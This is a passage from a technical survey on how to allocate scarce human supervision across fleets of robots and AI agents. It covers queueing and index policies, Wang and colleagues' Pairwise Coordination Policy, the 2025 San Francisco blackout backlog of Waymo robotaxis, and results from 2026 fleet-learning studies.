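The index makes sense only if raising the charge never makes help worthwhile in a state where it was not worthwhile before. This property, called indexability, can fail. A higher charge is a reason not to help a working robot now, but it is also a reason to avoid having to rescue the robot later. If robots often get stuck and rescues take a long time, the second reason may be stronger, so that preventive help becomes worthwhile only when the charge rises. There may then be no single charge at which helping and not helping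 are equally good.

Dahiya and colleagues give conditions that an engineer can check separately for each state of each robot. When a robot is merely unsure how to proceed and the operator drives it on to the next waypoint, the conditions always hold. When the operator can only return a stuck robot to normal at the same waypoint, they hold if the robot does not get stuck too often and the operator's chance of freeing it is not too small. In one example, that chance must be at least 14.6% per timestep. (The paper lists the robot's own chance of moving on as 30%, but its formula gives 14.6% only if that chance is 40%.)

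The conditions are stricter than necessary for the index to exist. Dahiya and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases at each of three discount factors and checked them numerically. At a discount factor of 0.99, the index existed in 940 cases, but only 452 met the conditions. At 0.9, it existed in 999 cases, and 700 met the conditions.

For fleets of up to four robots and two operators, the index's cost stayed within 1.13 times that of the best possible allocation. In fleets of up to 25 robots, where the optimum could not be computed, the index beat all the alternatives. The worst alternative was to send operators to stuck robots at random and ignore the rest. Looking one or two steps ahead worked better but became slow as fleets grew. With nine robots and three operators, a two-step search took about a minute per decision, while the index took about two millionths of a second once the computer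 had prepared a table of values.

These results do not prove that the index is always close to optimal. Whittle conjectured that it becomes close to optimal as the number of arms (here, robots) grows, but *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) recounts a counterexample that Weber and Weiss published in 1990. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) adds examples in which the index remains worse than optimal however many identical arms there are. In one of them, this happens because future rewards are discounted, as they are in Dahiya and colleagues' work. *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) reports that one of the conditions for the conjecture always holds if identical arms have at most three states each, but a delivery robot has many more states.

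The model also requires every robot's chances of success with and without help, though engineers could estimate these from records. Like Fleet-DAgger's model, it assumes operators lose no time switching between robots.

### Software agents that can find the answer themselves

Both methods score each robot without considering the others in the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that this can lead to the wrong choice. They study software agents that work for one person who is only sometimes available. In their main example, each agent handles a purchase for a manager who has not said how long a delivery time is acceptable.

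In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing information or do work that does not depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. If it finds the information first, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. The penalties are w for each period of delay, c for each search, κ for sending a question and η for answering it.

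An agent does not know whether the information is in the records at all. Let p be the chance that it is, and α the chance that a single search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance then falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%, because every failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

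If the agent has no other work and is waiting for an answer, another search is worthwhile as long as

q(k) (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which is the cost of the answer plus the cost of waiting an average of 1/a periods for it. With w and η at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the agent should keep searching until the chance of success falls below 3.3%, which happens after five failures. When it should first ask depends on κ, the cost of interrupting the manager. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60.

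### Why a busier agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do sometimes has more reason to interrupt someone than an agent with none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, and a single search settles whether it is. Let w, κ and η be 1, c be 0.1 and a be 0.5. An agent with nothing else to do has an average cost of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks at once, so it should search. With one period of other work left, its average cost is 3.6 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks at once, so it should ask.

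The busy agent can work while the manager answers, but a search would take time away from that work. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

Asking early is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, searching first would again be better, at a total cost of 3.6. The option to withdraw lowers the total cost by little more than 1% in this case, and it gives the manager more questions to answer. When agents can search repeatedly, Wang and colleagues find that it lowers the cost by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. In 19% to 40% of the cases they tested, withdrawal both lowered the cost and increased the number of answers.

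The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well a system uses the supervisor's attention. A strict budget for requests, like ThriftyDAgger's, could make robots less likely to ask early questions that would save time overall.

### How a third task can reverse the order

Wang and colleagues' main negative result is that no score based on each task alone always identifies the right question to answer first. They prove it with an example of three tasks, none of which has any other work left:

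- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the missing information.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager can supply the information.

The manager is always available and answers one question per period. A search costs 0.01, and asking and answering cost 0.05 each. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each question the manager could answer first.

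| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, answering A first is slightly better. When C is also waiting, answering B first is better, although nothing about A or B has changed. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both rankings, because A and B would keep the same scores when C joined.

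Answering B first has a lower expected cost than answering A first, because A's agent will probably succeed in its search, leaving the manager free for C in the next period. With all three waiting, the first period costs 5.61 whether the manager answers A while B's agent searches or the other way round. If the manager answers A, there is a 90% chance that B and C will both still need answers, at a further cost of 2.2, and a 10% chance that only C will, at 0.6. The expected total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.65. If the manager answers B, there is a 25% chance that A and C will both still need answers, at a further cost of 5.2, and a 75% chance that only C will, at 0.6. The expected total is 5.61 + 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 7.36.

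Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks, and in 3,942 of them one of the first two tasks was clearly the better one to answer first. The third task reversed that preference in 2.0% of these sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. (In the rest of the reversals, the best choice was to answer the third task or none at all.)

### Charging tasks for the delays they cause

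To take the other tasks into account, Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP). It starts from problems small enough to solve exactly. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had the manager to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j if they share the manager. The difference

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

is the price of sharing. Suppose the manager is available half the time, and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 can do nothing but wait for an answer. The cheaper task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. PCP estimates the cost of a whole set of tasks by adding up every Vᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it chooses the combination of questions, answers, searches and work with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

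The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack their information. PCP therefore gets the example with A, B and C right, because answering any one of the three questions leaves at most two tasks unresolved. Once no search can succeed, PCP is within a factor of two of the optimum. While searches can still succeed, there is no such general guarantee. A test can certify a particular case, but it takes about as much computation as solving that case exactly.

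Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% in the worst case. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

A version of PCP without the prices of sharing in effect gives each task its own score, because it estimates the future as a sum of separate costs. Its costs were only 1.24% above the optimum on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. So most of PCP's advantage over the simple rules comes from properly weighing up searching, asking and working for each task. Taking the other tasks into account adds less, at least in small sets. In larger simulations, the prices of sharing reduced costs by an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

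The calculation takes 44 milliseconds per decision with 48 tasks, which is fast enough for a fleet, but it relies on estimated probabilities. When PCP underestimated the manager's availability by 0.2, its average cost was 0.74% above the optimum, compared with 0.53% for the version without prices. But when both versions assumed half the true value of p, PCP was 0.64% above the optimum and the version without prices was 4.02% above it.

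In a case study, agents running on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol did the purchasing work. They extracted prices, calculated costs and looked for the delivery limit among misleading documents, while PCP or another rule determined when each agent would search, work or ask. A script filled the manager's role. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the coordination.

PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though in one it tied with two other rules. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the best plan was to ask every question, and the prices of sharing made no difference. The prices mattered most when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. PCP then cost 11.2% less on average than the version without prices, which never searched because no single agent gained enough from it. With only ten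 sets of tasks per setting, the savings varied widely, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

### How far the result applies to robots

The reversal with A, B and C happens because a waiting task may stop needing the manager. Similarly, a cart behind a parked van can cancel its request when the van leaves, and Fleet-DAgger's uncertain robots keep working and may get through by themselves. For fleets like these, a score that ignores the other robots can pick the wrong one to help first. The manager in the example was always available, so fully staffing the control room would not avoid the problem.

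Many robots cannot solve their own problem while they wait. Dahiya and colleagues assume that a stuck robot never frees itself. Some vehicles also stop for safety. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that if no remote specialist answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The stopped truck has no other work to do, and its request remains if the road ahead stays closed.

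In that situation, separate scores can give the best order. Wang and colleagues prove that if only the manager can help and no other work remains, the best order runs from the highest loss per minute of delay to the lowest. Their proof assumes that every answer takes equally long. When jobs differ in length, a rule that Smith published in 1956 divides each job's loss per minute by its length and puts the highest score first. A robot that loses 4 points a minute and needs eight minutes of help scores 0.5, while one that loses 1 point a minute and needs one minute scores 1 and should go first. The total loss is then 37 points instead of 41. Fleet-DAgger's priority scores put stuck robots first but ignore how long each repair will take. Including repair time could improve them while still scoring each robot separately.

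Smith's rule applies to a fixed set of jobs, but in a working fleet new requests keep arriving, and a rescued robot may soon get stuck again. Help is also less reliable than in Wang and colleagues' model, where every answer is correct and resolves the request. Aurora's trucks follow a specialist's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and a truck that cannot may need more help.

In the model, a failed search also does no damage beyond its cost and the time it takes. But a robot that tries and fails to free itself may become a bigger job for the supervisor, like the boats that balked. Wang and colleagues' finding that agents should search more when the manager is busy therefore does not carry over directly to robots.

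Another reason to consider the whole queue is that physical robots can block one another. If a stopped cart holds up others, the value of helping it depends on how many are behind it. Dahiya and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the robots do not affect one another. An allocation policy could still score each robot separately if the score included the number of robots it holds up.

Shared learning is harder to account for when each request is scored separately. Suppose ten robots in a fleet are uncertain about the same kind of gate and an eleventh is slightly less uncertain about a loading ramp. Once a supervisor has shown one robot how to pass the gate, the shared policy may improve enough for the other nine to manage alone. A single supervisor can benefit from this if the computer updates every score after each demonstration. But two supervisors who become free at the same time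 would both go to gates, even though the second would teach the fleet more at the ramp.

Another limitation of Scaled Autonomy is that its model sets the odds that an operator prefers robot A to robot B at e^(φ(A) − φ(B)), regardless of which other robots are waiting. In a case like Wang and colleagues' example, an expert would be right to help A when only A and B need attention, but B when C is also waiting. The network could not learn to make that switch, no matter how many times the expert demonstrated it.

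## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: a queue of robotaxis

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many of its traffic signals dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, soon had more cars asking for help than its remote staff could answer promptly, and some cars waited in the road.

The blackout shows what happens to a working remote-assistance system when one event sends a large part of a fleet into the same queue, a situation the experiments with learning fleets never included. It did not test a learning algorithm, however. Nobody compared rules for requesting help, and the staff advised the cars instead of driving them, so they did not produce the kind of recordings that ThriftyDAgger or Fleet-DAgger learns from.

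### What happened at the dark signals

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The company introduced these checks in its early days as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation spiked. This created a backlog, and the late answers added to the existing congestion.

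Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped before the intersection and others in the middle of it, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident found five at the traffic light outside his apartment. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

City supervisors held a hearing on the blackout in March 2026. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune had put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at "hundreds" of cars, so the 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their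 way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, who could see which car was blocking a fire engine. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

### Why the backlog formed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once. In his view, Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

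Koopman is probably right about the suspension, since a parked car has no traffic signals to ask about. But his distinction between software and management is hard to apply here, because the confirmation check is a request rule that is part of the software. Waymo's first remedy was to change how the cars behave, by giving them information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The company told the hearing that it had also given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a form of triage for urgent problems.

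The published numbers do not explain the backlog. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over six hours, each led to a request, and each request took one minute to answer, there would be about 19 requests a minute, enough to keep 19 people busy. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 people on duty. They also served other cities, but the estimate suggests that the requests were tightly bunched, took much longer than a minute or came repeatedly from the same cars.

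The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests several causes, which he labels speculation. The cars may have lost contact with the staff altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, though Waymo's account mentions only slow responses. The cars may also have rejected the advice they got. Or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays grow much longer than a staff shortage would.

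Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When one robotaxi blocks another, scoring each request separately can easily put the requests in the wrong order.

Smith also questions what the cars did while they waited. Engineers class a car as "level 4" if it can bring itself to a safe state without a person's help. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person as backup.

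### Later incidents and the regulators

Within days, a California regulator was looking into the stalled cars, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars that got stuck near the Presidio on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, so a long enough wait can disable a working car. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that flooded streets stalled several more in November. Traffic and flooding could explain these two later incidents without any queue for remote help.

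After the July incident, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules on how autonomous vehicles should operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

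The strongest regulatory action had a different cause. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. The company linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

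### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's hearing how many remote staff the company had for each car on the road. But two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The 70 include a US team that also deals with collisions and emergency services.

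The agents answer specific questions rather than watch the cars, and the car can use or reject their advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress nobody had ever driven one of its cars remotely on US roads. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training. An agent who sees a car blocking an ambulance therefore has few ways to move the car.

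GeokHub's *Waymo Defends Use of Remote Assistance Staff in Robotaxi Operations* reports that Waymo also said help normally arrives within seconds and the car usually resolves the situation before it needs the advice. If cars withdraw those requests, they spare the agents a good deal of work. But these statements describe ordinary days, and in a blackout the traffic signals stay dark until the power returns.

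### The number that no company disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

Aurora said only that the frequency "varies". In the letters published with Aurora's, May Mobility called its rate confidential and said it changes too fast to be a useful guide. Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. Readers can't tell how far the total fell without the number of sessions. TechYes reports that Waymo called its number of requests per mile "not material".

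Whether 70 agents are enough depends heavily on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer takes one minute, 70 agents can give at most 4,200 an hour, one for every 5.7 miles of driving. If the cars ask every 6 miles, the agents are busy about 94% of the time and any busy hour produces a queue. If they ask every 600 miles, the agents are busy less than 1% of the time. The ratio of 43 cars per agent is the same in both cases. Typical session length matters just as much, since ten-minute sessions would take up ten times as many agents.

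Markey also asked how long it takes before a person starts to deal with a request, but the figures in his report are mostly for network delay, which averages between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. That delay matters when someone steers a car remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 mph, but it is trivial for a car waiting in a backlog for advice.

More staff would not solve every problem, because agents can give wrong advice. Every company assured Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. An agent with a long queue may well make more such mistakes. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local driving licence, which no other company allows. His office has announced legislation on where remote staff work,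 their qualifications, network delays and what companies must report.

### Staffing for requests that come independently

When a fleet has many agents, a company can estimate how many it needs with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use. Let a be the average number of agents at work if nobody has to wait, and m the number on duty. The chance that a request has to wait is

P = A / (A + Σ aⁱ/i!)  with  A = (aᵐ/m!) · m/(m − a)

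where the sum runs from i = 0 to m − 1. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Unlike the one-supervisor queue of robots that stop and wait, it also assumes that the fleet is so large that waiting cars do not noticeably reduce the number of new requests.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated how many people would be needed to support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. He assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged from automatic driving in 2018, and that help takes five minutes. He also required enough staff that a vehicle would need help and find nobody free no more often than an airline pilot falls ill in flight. His estimate was 19,072 people, enough to cover all daily shifts and days off.

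The number is so small partly because independent requests even out in a large pool. Goodall's inputs imply that about 5,300 of the roughly 5,600 agents on duty would be at work in the busiest hour. That reserve of around 5% is enough to make waiting very rare.

But cars probably ask for help much more often than Goodall assumed. At his rates, Waymo's 3,000 cars would keep less than one agent busy even if they all drove day and night, but Waymo has 70 on duty. A disengagement differs from a request for help, and a car can ask a routine question at a dark signal without any failure of its driving system.

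Goodall did simulate an emergency, adding a million vehicles to the busiest hour as if people were fleeing a terrorist attack. On the night shift, 57% of requests would wait, but for only eight seconds on average. The waits stay this short because each vehicle still requests help at its usual rate. In San Francisco, each car requested help more often than usual, and the number of cars hardly mattered.

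### When one event makes every car ask

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis. Each asks for help once every ten hours on average, and each answer takes three minutes. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which keeps five agents busy. With 12 agents on duty, the Erlang C formula gives a chance of about 0.6% that a request has to wait.

Then the power fails, and within a few minutes every car reaches a dark signal and requests help. The 1,000 requests amount to 3,000 minutes of work, which takes 12 agents 250 minutes, so the average car waits about two hours. After a car gets its answer, it soon reaches another dark signal. The 12 agents can free four cars a minute, so if a car drives for ten minutes on average before it stops again, only about 40 of the 1,000 are moving at any time. To answer every request without a wait, the company would need more than 230 agents, about twenty times its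 usual staff.

If the cars asked for help at only one dark signal in 20, those requests would keep about 15 agents busy. Waymo has fewer than that on duty, but it could plausibly call in a few more. Its change to the cars' behaviour may therefore help more than any realistic amount of hiring, but it also means the cars cross many more dark junctions without asking for help.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole city. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a government that stops all automated vehicles in an area, for example by altering their digital maps. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If all of them needed a remote driver at once, they would overwhelm the 19,072 people in his earlier estimate, most of whom would be off duty. Even if all 5,600 agents on the day shift helped only vehicles in Boston, each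 would have 26 to help, which would take over two hours at five minutes per vehicle.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies requests for help that arrive in batches. It mainly considers batches from a single car. When the car predicts trouble, a computer simulates many ways the scene might develop and sends them all to remote staff at once. The mathematics also applies when several cars request help at the same time. The paper shows that doubling the size of the batches doubles the staff needed, while doubling the number of batches less than doubles it, because random variations between separate batches partly cancel out.

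A rough version of their rule, for batches of n requests, is

staff ≈ nλ/μ + z √( n(n + 1)λ / 2μ )

where λ is the number of batches per minute, 1/μ is the average length of help in minutes, and z is about 3.1 if the staff should be too few only one time in a thousand. Suppose the work keeps 100 agents busy on average. If requests arrive singly, the company needs about 131 agents. If they arrive in tens, it needs about 172 for exactly the same amount of work. By this rule, a manager who sees only the average number of requests per hour will hire too few people. Daw and colleagues offer it only as a guide to intuition, and it may not hold when batches are rare. A blackout is one huge batch, and to answer it without delay a company would need almost as many agents as cars.

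### Cars that spare one another a request

Cars could also reduce the number of requests by working together. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyses automated cars that merge onto a highway among human drivers. A supervisor takes over a merge if the merging car and a car on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. The takeover cannot wait, so if every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised.

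If an automated car on the highway transmits its planned path, the merging car no longer has to allow for everything it might do. A cooperating car can also slow down to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind it. In one example with five cooperating cars, the chance that a given human-driven car triggers a takeover falls by 22%. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperating cars, it falls by about 44%, and with 15 cooperating cars by about 68%. Without communication between cars, the number of supervisors needed rises with the share of automated cars on the road, but with cooperation each supervisor can look after more cars as that share grows.

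Hickert and colleagues also assume independent requests and leave out congestion around the merge point, so their numbers don't apply to a blackout. The idea could still help during one. If the 1,000 robotaxis in the example were waiting at 100 junctions, and one answer could serve every car at a junction, the agents would answer the first wave of requests in 25 minutes instead of 250. A shared answer could establish whether a signal is out, but each car would still have to determine separately when the junction is clear.

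## The learning fleets of 2026 and the people who watch them

The robotaxi companies disclosed little about how often their cars need human help. Laboratories that train robot arms publish more, and in 2026 several of them ran fleets of real robots that learned from human interventions, on a scale Fleet-DAgger had reached only in simulation.

### Sixteen robots with one policy

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots built by AgiBot. Four robots shared four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other 12, in groups of three, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made fruit juice or packed shoes. Each attempt at one of these longer tasks takes three to five minutes. The fleet learned for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours.

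Every attempt goes into a shared store, whether it succeeds or fails. If a person takes over, the store keeps their actions in the same form as the robot's. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success and 0 if not. A network Q, much like the one behind ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, then learns how likely success is after a given second of movement. Until an attempt ends, its training target is

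y = γᴴ × (the τ quantile of Q over recorded actions in the next state)

where H is 30 timesteps, or one second, and γ is 0.9999. ThriftyDAgger's target assumes that the robot will carry on with its own policy. This one assumes a better action than usual. If τ is 0.75, the assumed action is better than three quarters of those on record. If most robots fumble a lid but a few attempts and a few human corrections get it on, Q reflects the ones that worked. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q, while keeping it close to the policy it started from.

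HG-DAgger copies a correction because a person made it. Here, a correction that ends in failure can count against the actions in it.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after them | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

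The headline figure of 95% includes partial credit, so it is not strictly a success rate. Grocery attempts either succeed or fail, but evaluators scored the long tasks step by step, giving half a point for a step that needed a second try. A six-step run with one failed step would still score 0.83, so robots that average 0.91 may leave a good share of their runs unfinished.

### How much the corrections added

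Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the rise from 0.88 to 0.95 came from the corrections and how much from the robots' own attempts, and they did not test their method without corrections. Of the two rival methods, RECAP, which also scores actions by how well they turn out, learned from about 120 robot-hours of autonomous attempts, while HG-DAgger learned from about 60 robot-hours that included corrections. Both averaged 0.85, so extra robot time may be able to replace some human help, though the two methods differ in other ways.

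People did most of the hands-on work before the four hours began. They had recorded 337 hours of demonstrations and guided the robots through another 188 hours of deliberately exploring ways to fail. Even if operators had steered every robot for all 60 robot-hours, they would have added only about 11% to that total.

During the four hours, an operator took over when they judged that an attempt needed correcting. Wang and colleagues do not say how many operators there were, how long they spent watching or steering, or what should happen when nobody is free. In their published algorithm, a robot carries on until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and never stops to wait for help.

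The fleet already has most of what it would need to ask for help. In one successful tea-making attempt, the most likely value in the network's estimate rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. In a failed one, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 and then levelled off. A robot could ask for help when this value stops rising, but Wang and colleagues use the estimates only for training. The estimates would probably need adjusting first, because the network also learns from attempts that people rescued. It may rate a state highly because a person once recovered from it, even if the robot could not.

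### Ninety-six robots that copy their own successes

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used up to 96 AgiBot robots and trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. Each policy learned first from demonstrations, then from human corrections through HG-DAgger, and finally from the robots' own attempts. In the final stage, operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and put the objects back, but no longer gave demonstrations or corrections.

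The method for the final stage, called FERT, uses each failure to search for relevant successes:

1. Take up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the failed attempt ended.
2. Search the fleet's stored successes for stretches that look similar, allowing the successful robot to take up to twice as long.
3. Keep the ten best matches, with an extra second on either side.
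4. Train the policy to imitate successful actions, drawing most often on the stretches that the searches have found.

Each one-second piece of a successful attempt has a priority w, and training picks pieces in proportion to it. After each search,

w ← 0.88w + overlap

where the overlap is the share of the piece that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new piece starts at 0.5. If the next search retrieves all of it, its priority becomes 1.44, compared with 0.44 for a piece that the search passed over, so training uses it about 3.3 times as often.

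Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not taken part in training:

| Task | Robots in final stage | Demonstrations only | After corrections | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
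| Packing a phone box | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Corrections account for more of the improvement than the final stage does, about 45 percentage points on average compared with 16. Without corrections, the robots would have had very few successes to copy on the phone box.

Copying successes is not enough by itself either. With 16 robots packing phone boxes, FERT raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, but training on all successes equally instead lowered it to 64.2%. Small fleets also made some policies worse. With eight robots, the success rate fell to 70.8% on the phone box and from 81.7% to 75.0% on the stool, possibly because such a small fleet had not yet succeeded in all the situations where some of its robots failed.

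FERT also beat RECAP and a single-robot learning method by about 12 points each, although both of those methods received further human corrections. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of corrections because the amounts of data were so different. For the phone box, RECAP learned from 1,436 attempts, while the 96-robot run alone collected 9,834.

### Which corrections the robots kept

In the correction stage, a person watched the robots and took over when they saw the need. Yu and colleagues then discarded much of what the person did, keeping only one-second pieces of successful attempts in which the person was in control throughout. They also dropped pieces that began just after a takeover, when people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. During training, they skipped the pieces that the policy fit worst, though they acknowledge that a poor fit does not prove that the person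 made a mistake.

Under these rules, robots normally learn nothing from a takeover that lasts less than a second or comes too late to save the attempt. They would have learned nothing from most of SafeDAgger's interventions, which were brief.

In the stored attempts from this stage, people controlled the robot for between 40% of the time (plugging in a charger) and 75% (arranging flowers). For the phone box, the share was 58%. If that 58% held for all attempts, one person could keep up with fewer than two robots, and 16 robots would need at least ten people. The true share may be lower, because these figures exclude failed attempts, some of which may have failed for lack of help.

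Using more than four robots did not raise HG-DAgger's success rate. On the stool, the rate was 80.0% with four or eight robots and 63.3% with 16. On the charger, it was 59.2% with four or eight. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots, though changes in the data could also explain the results. If the first explanation is right, this would be the first sign in a physical fleet that too little human attention makes robots learn less. To confirm it, they would need to report how many people watched each fleet and how many failures nobody caught.

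The operators were also not especially good at the tasks. Six people who steered the robots by remote control packed the phone box successfully 75% of the time, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. Once a policy succeeds 98% of the time, an average operator who takes over may lower the success rate.

### A lunch break for 96 robots

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, and every robot stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. The run lost 96 robot-hours to this break and 8.3 to technical faults.

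Outside the lunch break, about 65 robots were moving at any moment and 31 were not. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so the average pause per attempt was about 78 seconds. Faults account for only about three of those seconds. For most of the rest, people were presumably labelling the attempt and putting the phone, charger, manual and case back, or the robot was waiting for someone to come. Yu and colleagues do not report the working and waiting times separately or give the number of operators. If labelling and resetting took half a minute per attempt, the work would keep 12 people busy.

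In the final stage, the robots no longer needed skilled corrections, but they still needed people to reset them. A robot stood still when nobody was free to do this, which was harmless at a table. Real customers would take the packed box away and bring the next one, so much of this resetting is part of training rather than the job.

The need for rescues should fall once such a fleet is at work. At 24 attempts a minute, raising the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% cuts failures from five a minute to one every two and a half minutes. But the failures may not be spread evenly across the fleet. Two of the robots failed most of their attempts during the training run, and robots like these could take up much of an operator's day.

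### Who decides when to help

Both fleets relied on a person to notice trouble instead of having the robots ask for help, and so did earlier work at AgiBot. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) also ran HG-DAgger across a fleet in *SOP*, the system that *Learning while Deploying* builds on. They describe Fleet-DAgger as confined to simulation, but it was also tested with four real arms.

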